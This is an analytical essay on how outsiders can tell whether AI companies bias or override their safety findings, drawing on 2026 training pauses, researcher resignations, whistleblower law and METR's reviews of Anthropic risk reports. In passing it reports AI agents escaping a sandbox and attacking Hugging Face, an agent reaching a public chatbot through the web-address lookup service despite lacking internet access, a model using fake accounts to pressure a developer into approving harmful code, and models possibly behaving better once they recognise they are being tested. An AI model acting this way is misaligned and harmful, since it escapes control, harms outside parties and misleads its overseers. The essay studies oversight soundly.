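OpenAI stopped or slowed work several times in 2026 because of something it had found. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the pre-launch tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures.

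OpenAI discovered a more serious failure on July 20. Its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing models, and hundreds of them were attacking the AI company Hugging Face. Separately, on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. New monitoring was using about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

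These measures were expensive, and they prove that a safety finding could change what OpenAI's leaders did, though not that it always would. The Hugging Face attack had harmed an outside company, and the public was going to hear about it. A firm that ignores its private findings would probably have paused too, so the pause does little to distinguish a conscientious firm from a careless one.

The decision to slow Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on preliminary results from its own tests before the model had hurt anyone. But it did so less than three weeks after discovering the attack, when it had other reasons to look careful. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom called the company's effort legitimate, but argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the same finding might have had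 less effect at a company whose staff were content.

A second pause followed in September. OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the agent found it could send questions to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. In arguing that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. According to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026), the company stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tried to break the system again.

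This response addressed the finding directly. An assumption had failed, and OpenAI said what it would check before restarting. But Kahn points out that the escape suggests the August improvements were insufficient. Resuming training in August would count as an override only if someone had warned of this gap and the leaders had gone ahead for reasons that didn't address the warning. Kahn reports no such warning, so it seems more likely that the August checks missed the gap.

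Nobody can tell from the pauses how often OpenAI overrides its findings, because a company is more likely to announce a finding it acted on than one it ignored. Four interventions would be impressive if there had been four serious findings, but much less so if there had been forty. To tell the difference, an outsider would need a list of all the serious findings and what the company did about each.

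### Thresholds published in advance

An override is easier to identify if the company has said beforehand which result would stop a launch. The invented company promised not to launch if more than 2% of answers were dangerous. When its team finds 9%, the chief executive can't plausibly call the warning vague. Under the rule, the only acceptable answer to the finding is one that brings the rate down to 2% or less.

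OpenAI's 2025 framework had a rule of this kind for hacking. A model would reach the "Critical" level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

The Astra case shows how much discretion such a rule can leave a company. On August 18, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and testing met its new security requirements, while a significant amount of work remained paused. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The same day, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon, with the strongest tools open only to a limited group of testers. None of this clearly broke the rule, which required a halt only until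 OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI had described stricter ones in August. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards. To check whether it kept its promise, an outsider would need to know when it formally adopted a standard for the Critical level and what Astra training it had allowed before then.

A company can also change the rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both commitments to halt development and procedures for updating the policy as features these policies share. Updates are often necessary, since a threshold written before anyone has seen a capable model may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But suppose the invented company finds 9% on Monday, raises its limit to 10% on Wednesday and launches on Friday. The launch complies with the revised policy, but the company overrode the finding when it raised the limit. An outsider should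 therefore apply the limit in force when the result came in, and ask whether the reasons for raising it had anything to do with the danger.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the revision to Astra. OpenAI had a good reason to revise the framework, because the July attack had shown that a model could do harm during testing, before any launch. According to Axios, most of the document also dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The timing could look like an attempt to escape a rule that was about to apply, but OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework, which a company trying to avoid the label would hardly have done.

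Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI could still study the subject, but an alarming result would no longer cross a threshold in the framework, so a launch after such a result would be harder to recognise as an override. The revised framework does give criteria for the risks it tracks, including that the harm must be measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because OpenAI published these criteria, outsiders can at least argue about whether mass manipulation meets them.

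## What do dissent and resignations show?

Published thresholds help an outsider only if somebody reveals what the tests found. The company's researchers usually know, and some speak out, most often as they leave. The content of one researcher's complaint is usually more informative than the number of departures, which news reports tend to focus on. A safety team could lose half its staff after a biased finding, an overridden one or a generous offer from a rival.

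### Four kinds of complaint

Imagine that four researchers leave the invented chatbot company, each with a different complaint.

| Complaint | What the researcher might say | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers couldn't work or publish honestly | "They told us to leave out the long conversations." | A biased or suppressed finding |
| Managers ignored sound advice | "The chief executive read our 9% and launched anyway to beat a rival." | An overridden finding |
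| The company withheld resources | "We asked for time to test 500 long conversations and got enough for 100." | Neither yet, though the missing tests may bias a later finding |
| The whole strategy is wrong | "Nobody should be selling medical chatbots yet." | Neither |

Suppose someone publicly complains of an ignored warning after 10% of overridden findings and 1% of biased ones. One such complaint favours an override with a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1. If a resignation without a stated reason is equally likely after either failure, its likelihood ratio is 1, and even ten such resignations don't help tell the two failures apart.

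A dramatic statement can be just as uninformative. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes the letter that Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted when he left in February. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to act on one's values, but he didn't specify why he was leaving. Roger Boisjoly, by contrast, could name a temperature, a date and the managers who had heard his warning.

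### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research

Economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. He had found it difficult to publish high-quality research there, according to a *WIRED* report excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. Four anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures.

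Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. But because it was also putting AI into the world, he wrote, it had to take responsibility for the outcomes and should therefore "build the solutions" as well as raise problems.

That could describe two different policies. The company might publish a study of job losses together with a proposal for dealing with them, or it might hold the study back until somebody has a proposal, which could take years. The second policy would suppress the finding, even if everyone involved thought they were being responsible.

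OpenAI denies suppressing research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) quotes spokesperson Rob Friedlander as saying that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. This doesn't answer the complaint, because a bigger team can still publish mostly good news. Insiders pointed to one favourable report, which found that OpenAI's products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. To check the accusation, an outsider would need a list of the team's finished studies, including what each found and when, if ever, it was published.

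Nobody in these reports names a study that OpenAI withheld, and Cunningham declined to comment. But two people from other teams had made similar complaints. Miles Brundage, who led policy research, said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April, described a "chilling effect" on research about AI's risks and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish.

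A single quarrel within one team is unlikely to explain all three complaints. They may not be fully independent, since Brundage and Kokotajlo worked on related subjects at the same company. Some of the limits may also have protected trade secrets. Still, the complaints together make it more likely that OpenAI's published research was biased or incomplete. They are not evidence that managers ignored a warning before a launch.

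### Jan Leike's missing computing power

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company had pledged a fifth of its computing power. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His more specific complaint was about resources. TechYes reports that he said his team had lost priority and couldn't get the computing power for "crucial" work. People often quote the "shiny products" line as though he were describing an override.

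Leike ran the team, so he would have known what it asked for and what it received. The *New Yorker* later reported that the team got only a small part of what OpenAI had promised. This supports him, but less strongly than a report from sources unconnected with the team would. His complaint is good evidence that OpenAI did less safety research than it had promised, but not that managers ignored a result.

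Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same week. The two departures look alike in a tally, but Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most work) that was "both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024). Six months earlier, he had written secret memos accusing Altman of lying. He may have changed his mind, since he later apologised for his part in removing Altman, or he may have been polite. A friendly farewell is therefore weak evidence that the person leaving had no complaint.

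### An objection to "adult mode"

Complaints that managers ignored a specific safety result are harder to find. One of the closer cases involves Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. According to CNN (2026), OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false". The company said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

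Even if OpenAI did fire her for objecting, that would show retaliation, not necessarily that the company overrode a safety finding. Her objection might have rested on a test showing that children could get past the age check, or on a judgement that the company shouldn't sell such a product at all. If there was a test, an outsider would want to know its result and how her superiors responded to it.

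### Jacob Coxon and the race

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had also worked at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

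Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, confirmed that staff sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees are more worried than junior ones. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

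This warning doesn't fit either failure well. If Anthropic's interests had distorted its staff's view of the danger, we would expect them to be more reassuring. Nobody suppressed the view, since Hubinger and Marks could post it under their own names while working there. The company's leaders had not simply dismissed the warning either, because they share much of the worry and have a reason for going ahead.

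Whether that reason is good depends on how Anthropic's participation changes the total risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without Anthropic in the race. Taking part would be a reasonable response to the warning if adding a careful competitor lowered that chance to 15%, but not if adding another competitor only made everyone hurry and raised it to 22%. Nobody has measured these numbers, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, so calling the decision an override assumes an answer to the question Coxon and Anthropic disagree about.

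Coxon was well placed to judge the pace of development but perhaps not the results of safety tests. LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) quotes him as saying he had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Fortune (2025) had already reported a similar complaint about the race itself from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher.

Agreement from two people who stayed is stronger evidence than two more resignations would have been, because they still had jobs to lose. But their agreement about the danger doesn't mean they think Anthropic is irresponsible. Their openness also doesn't show that staff could reveal everything. A company may tolerate a general warning that AI could end the world, which makes its product sound powerful, and still forbid an employee to disclose that a model due out next week failed a particular test.

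### David Robinson and twelve safety reports

David Robinson was well placed to know about any biased reporting at OpenAI. He led transparency work on its safety team, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). In October 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

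Robinson criticised the company's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one human error can't cause a disaster.

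Robinson's complaint is mainly about strategy, and it is fairly measured. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he thought the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". In the passages that news outlets quoted, he didn't accuse anyone of doctoring a report or ignoring a particular result.

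That omission is modest evidence against crude interference with the reports, because a resignation essay would be a natural place to mention it. The evidence is weaker because Robinson oversaw the reports himself. If he had called the 12 reports misleading, he would have had to explain why he helped publish them. He may also have owed OpenAI confidentiality about individual launches.

One of his remarks does bear on the research. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he calls the industry's measures of how well AI matches human values "coarse". An honest team using coarse measures can miss a danger, so a reassuring report based on them is biased only if the company's interest led the team to rely on them or to claim more certainty than they allow.

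Robinson also wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, much less make them. That sounds like the earlier complaints about hurried testing of GPT-4o. The leadership could not have rejected a proposal for slower launches if staff never had time to draft one.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin reports that it did so in the week of the essay, when it shelved a planned Astra launch after the model failed its safety tests. But Robinson was worried about failures that a company discovers only after they have happened.

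Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, collects online reactions, including a demand that people who resign for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone.

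A person's motive matters most when outsiders have only that person's word for a claim. Robinson also wrote that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could check that against its staff records, and his shares would not affect the result.

### Counting the people who leave

The best-known departure count comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described the departures as people "individually giving up", but said he couldn't speak to the reason for every resignation.

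Losing 14 of 30 staff in about eight months is a lot. If a fifth of such staff normally leave each year, about four of the 30 would leave in eight months on average, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 67,000. If two fifths normally leave each year, about nine would leave on average, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 3%. Both calculations assume that people decided independently, which they probably didn't. When a team's leaders resign, their colleagues have a new reason to look elsewhere, and a rival may hire several of them together.

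So ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain the departures unless it was already very high. But judging how much safety work OpenAI lost would also require knowing how many people it hired. If it had recruited 20 safety researchers in the same months, the group would have grown from 30 to 36 despite the departures. The best comparison would be with OpenAI's other researchers. If nearly half of them had also left, the cause would probably be the company or the job market rather than safety work.

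Reassignments also complicate the count. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after Leike resigned, but Kokotajlo said that some of its remaining members had moved to teams where they could do similar work. A list of disbanded teams would overstate that loss. A list of resignations would miss a safety researcher who moved to advertising within the same company.

Resignations in protest are hard to distinguish from moves to a rival company. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over Leike's responsibilities, left for Anthropic that August. A researcher might move to Anthropic because they prefer its approach to safety, want better pay or have friends there.

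The same problems affect the count of departures for 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* groups Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, with other departures, including Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, and Johannes Heidecke, who ran the Safety Systems team. But Heidecke left as OpenAI was merging safety into its research organisation. The Next Web reports that Mark Chen, the research chief, told staff that safety work should influence launch decisions earlier and more directly.

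If the merger works as Chen described, managers will hear warnings sooner and may find them harder to ignore. But safety researchers may also report to people who want their models to pass, which would make a biased finding more likely. The number of people who left during the merger doesn't help predict which will happen.

### Why people stay silent

An absence of complaints is hard to interpret because people who speak out can lose money. OpenAI's exit documents reportedly contained non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise the company) that could threaten departing employees' equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Someone who shared his concerns but needed the money might well have signed. After a public outcry in 2024, Altman acknowledged the problem and promised to revise the terms, according to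 Longterm Wiki.

If OpenAI kept that promise, the silence of people who left later is somewhat more informative, because they would risk less by criticizing the company. They may still hold shares that would lose value if the company's reputation suffered, and they may want to work for another AI company. Confidentiality duties can also prevent them from giving the details that would make a complaint useful.

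Public support can be ambiguous for the same reasons. Gizmodo reports that 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter asking the board to reinstate Altman in November 2023. Sutskever signed it too, soon after helping to remove Altman. Refusing to sign is conspicuous when 96% of a company has signed, so some signatures may reflect fear of standing out or of losing the company.

Employees may also fear dismissal. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information but did not say what the information was. Achiam argued that this detail was crucial to judging whether such a damaging step was justified.

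Any company might have dismissed the researchers if they passed on technical secrets that would help a rival, but if they passed on an alarming test result that OpenAI was withholding, they were exposing a suppressed finding. Their former colleagues can't easily tell from the announcement which disclosures are safe, so some may disclose nothing.

A team can also stop dissenting because the people who disagreed with the company have left. Suppose five of the invented company's ten safety researchers think the 9% should stop the launch, and four of them resign. Only one of the remaining six is worried, so the next safety report may describe a broad consensus even though nobody has changed their mind. Kokotajlo warned of something like this when he said that the majority and people's incentives shape which views seem reasonable at a company.

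Biased research may also provoke less dissent than an override, since researchers who believe their results have no reason to resign over them. Cunningham could complain because he noticed the pressure, but a colleague who had come to share the company's preferences about what to study might not have noticed it.

Silence is still only weak evidence of bias. With the invented rates used earlier, nobody complains that a warning was ignored after 99% of biased findings and 90% of overridden ones, so silence is only 1.1 times as likely after a biased finding.

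### What whistleblower law covers

Legal protection could reveal more complaints, but much of it applies to reports that the public never sees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting dangers or use contracts to stop them. The employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate.

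The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that harms its users one at a time would probably not meet that definition, no matter how many warnings the chief executive had ignored. These provisions would not cover Cunningham's complaint about economic research, and they probably would not cover Coxon's job in pre-training.

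In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They mainly protect people who report to their employer or a regulator, and protect those who go to the press only under certain conditions. Reports to an employer or regulator may prompt an investigation without outsiders learning anything. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports, anonymized and aggregated, so the public may learn how many people complained but very little about what they said.

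## What does it mean when outsiders confirm or contradict a company's results?

Outsiders can check some of a company's results without waiting for an employee to speak out. If a university repeats the invented company's test and gets the same number, the company's finding probably wasn't biased. If the university gets a worse number, the company may have biased its test, made a mistake or tested something slightly different.

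### What agreement and disagreement suggest

If the company's own report put the rate of dangerous answers in long conversations at 9%, and the university also finds 9%, then the safety team measured the danger correctly. Anyone who wants to know why the chatbot launched has to look at what the managers did.

In the example with the leaked memo, the outsider who had read it put the probability of bias at 22% and of an override at 74%, with each figure including the chance that both happened. They expected a laboratory to get a materially worse result than the company for 60% of biased findings and 15% of others, and to roughly agree with the company for the remaining 40% and 85%. If the laboratory does agree, the probability of bias falls to 12%, which partly clears the researchers. The probability of an override rises only to 75%, so the agreement is almost no evidence about the chief executive.

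Agreement also covers only the question that both teams asked. If the company tested only short conversations and got 1%, a careful repeat will get 1% as well. Exact repeats, however many, would not reveal the 9% in long conversations, so they are unlikely to expose a company that biases its research by choosing a convenient question.

One contradiction is weak evidence of bias, because honest teams make mistakes too. Suppose a biased team's errors make its employer look good nine times out of ten, and an honest team's errors do so five times out of ten. One such error then favours bias by only 1.8 to 1, but five out of five favour it by about 19 to 1, provided the five errors had separate causes. In 2024, Anthropic ran some of its tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. That one omission could have made the model look safer on every affected test, so counting each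 test as a separate error would exaggerate the evidence.

### Repeats, new tests and reviews of arguments

In a **replication**, outsiders repeat a test or study to see whether the result holds. They may find a faulty calculation or an unrepresentative sample. In a **new test**, they ask the model different questions about the same danger, which can show that the company's questions were too easy. In a **review of an argument**, they read the company's evidence and judge whether its conclusion follows, usually without measuring anything themselves.

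According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside groups until recently often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo argues this is too late, because some of the most severe dangers may arise while a company is still using the model internally. Apollo wants to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the attack on Hugging Face started during development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it.

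When a company says that outsiders have checked its risk assessment, the outsiders have usually reviewed an argument, because nobody can replicate a judgement that a risk is "low". One reason, given by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

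Outsiders can confirm a company's results and still disagree with the company about what caused them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. The institute and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they had realised they were being tested. If the models had realised it, both sets of results make them look safer than they are.

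### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

METR found a lot wrong with one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, mostly by reading it closely and asking questions. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's tests of independent work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

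METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had privately put the chance at 40%, they would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

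The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Respondents read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a higher danger level, and the key question was in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, having run randomised trials on that subject with software developers.

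Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or lowered their estimate of the model's abilities on reflection. It didn't follow up with the 11 who had given the reassuring answer, so if two of them had misread the question in the opposite direction, it would probably never have found out. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it thought people might feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than in a survey.

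One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer. The missing answer mattered because Anthropic had claimed that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and one person could make that false.

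METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Showing that AI can't completely replace researchers doesn't rule out the danger, because AI might still run all the experiments while people choose the overall direction, and that could speed up progress enormously. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous kinds of research, but said Anthropic should have argued for this explicitly.

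METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It eventually agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the key fields, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so.

The flaws in the survey nearly all made the model look safer. Anthropic's report also left out the word "modest" when it described the key question, which slightly overstated the result. But these flaws come from one survey and may all have arisen because its writers expected a particular answer. Deception seems unlikely, because Anthropic had disclosed the five awkward responses in the model's system card and told METR about the missing answer itself. The finding was biased in a milder sense if the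 company's interest produced that expectation. If the staff simply believed, from using the model, that it wasn't good enough, the survey was just badly designed. Either way, the survey didn't give managers an alarming result to override.

### How a faulty finding can support a true conclusion

Anthropic could be right about Opus 4.6 and still have had a poor reason for thinking so. If a grading program mistakenly marks every answer as safe, it will report a danger rate of 0% for both a harmless chatbot and a deadly one. That result is equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it is no evidence of safety, even if the chatbot turns out to be harmless.

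Anthropic's survey was better than that, but its coarse options made it much weaker evidence than it seemed. An employee might choose "below 50%" 90% of the time if the true chance were 1%, and 70% of the time if it were 30%. One such answer would then favour 1% over 30% by less than 1.3 to 1. Sixteen such answers would be stronger evidence than one, but weaker than 16 independent observations, because everyone had read the same leading introduction.

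This matters because the company may use the same method on its next model. If that model is dangerous, a similar survey could miss the danger and leave managers without a warning. An outsider who confirmed only the conclusion would have given Anthropic more reason to trust the survey. METR avoided this by giving separate verdicts on the conclusion and the evidence for it.

A favorable review can also hide how weak a report was at first. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators agreed that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage and found the evidence rigorous enough to support this. A previous version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, but the final one listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. Readers get a better report this way, but they can't tell from the final version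 what the company would have published without a reviewer.

METR published two versions of its review of the February 2026 section, one of the text as Anthropic first released it and one that allowed for expected corrections. METR (2026) did the same for a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. In both cases, the first version is more useful for judging the company's own research.

### When competitors test each other

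In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. A competitor has a reason to look for faults, so its praise deserves more weight than a company's praise for itself.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. In one set of tests, users tried to make a model break instructions from its operator. The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When OpenAI tested whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming overall in tests for it.

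Anthropic's results weren't flattering to the company either. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which summarizes its tests, o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most of the dimensions measured. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved more worryingly than comparable Claude models, particularly in helping people who wanted to cause harm. No model showed egregious misalignment.

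These rankings are less reliable than they look. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found while trying to break particular OpenAI models. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's good score was to be expected, and that Claude might have other weaknesses these prompts would miss. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude performed as well as o3 once OpenAI had allowed for the automated grader's mistakes. Both companies had also relaxed some safeguards for the tests, so the failure rates don't estimate how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

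VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's scientists as saying that designing these scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". Two honest teams could therefore rank the same models differently. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that the same Anthropic scientists called the science of alignment testing "new and far from mature".

OpenAI said that Anthropic's results on its reasoning models resembled what it had found internally. This is modest evidence against bias in OpenAI's own tests, and it would have been stronger if OpenAI had published its internal results before seeing Anthropic's. The comparison provides no evidence about whether either company overrode its safety findings, because neither examined how the other decided to launch its models.

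### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath test

A company's figure can differ greatly from an outsider's for several innocent reasons. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI created to measure AI ability. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, then its most powerful reasoning model, had solved more than 25% of them. Rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. In April 2025, Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3 and got about 10%.

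Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that size. On a test of 300 questions, a model that normally gets 25% right would usually score within about 5 points of that on another set of similar questions. Something about the two tests must have differed, and there were at least three possible explanations.

OpenAI and Epoch tested different versions of o3. Dataconomy reports that the public version had smaller computing budgets than the one OpenAI tested in December, and that OpenAI's Wenda Zhou described it as more optimised for speed and real-world use. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch suggested that OpenAI may also have given its version more computing time per problem or better supporting software. Epoch also used an updated release of the problem set.

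Separating these causes would require changing one thing at a time, for example by running the December model on the newer questions and then running the public model with the larger computing budget. If the score dropped only when the computing budget did, the dispute would be about what OpenAI was selling, not whether it had calculated its score correctly.

OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%. The company didn't hide the less impressive result, but its headline number was a more flattering one that customers couldn't get from the product it later launched. The gap alone isn't enough reason to conclude that OpenAI made the headline number up.

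OpenAI's connection to the test gave people another reason for suspicion. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was setting aside for independent testing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI verbally agreed not to train its models on the material.

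The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check of that promise, because a model that had learned the answers to the other problems should do noticeably worse on these. But with only 50 questions, a score of 25% could easily vary by 12 points by chance, so the check would detect only a large difference.

Epoch was free to publish its own results, and its sponsor's money evidently didn't prevent it from publishing one that made the sponsor look worse. But both scores came from a test with many faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Two laboratories that use the same faulty answer key can get matching results that are both wrong.

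### Who controls the review

The value of a reviewer's verdict depends on how likely the reviewer was to say the same about a better or worse report. Suppose a friendly reviewer criticises 40% of flawed reports and 5% of sound ones, while a hostile reviewer criticises 95% of flawed reports and 60% of sound ones. The friendly reviewer is 8 times as likely to criticise a flawed report as a sound one, but the hostile reviewer is only about 1.6 times as likely. Approval is stronger evidence when it comes from the hostile reviewer, who is 8 times as likely to approve a sound report as a flawed one, compared with about 1.6 times for the friendly reviewer.

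*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too friendly with the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that METR would often have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. These are good reasons to discount METR's agreement that Anthropic's models posed little risk, but they also make its criticism of the February survey more credible.

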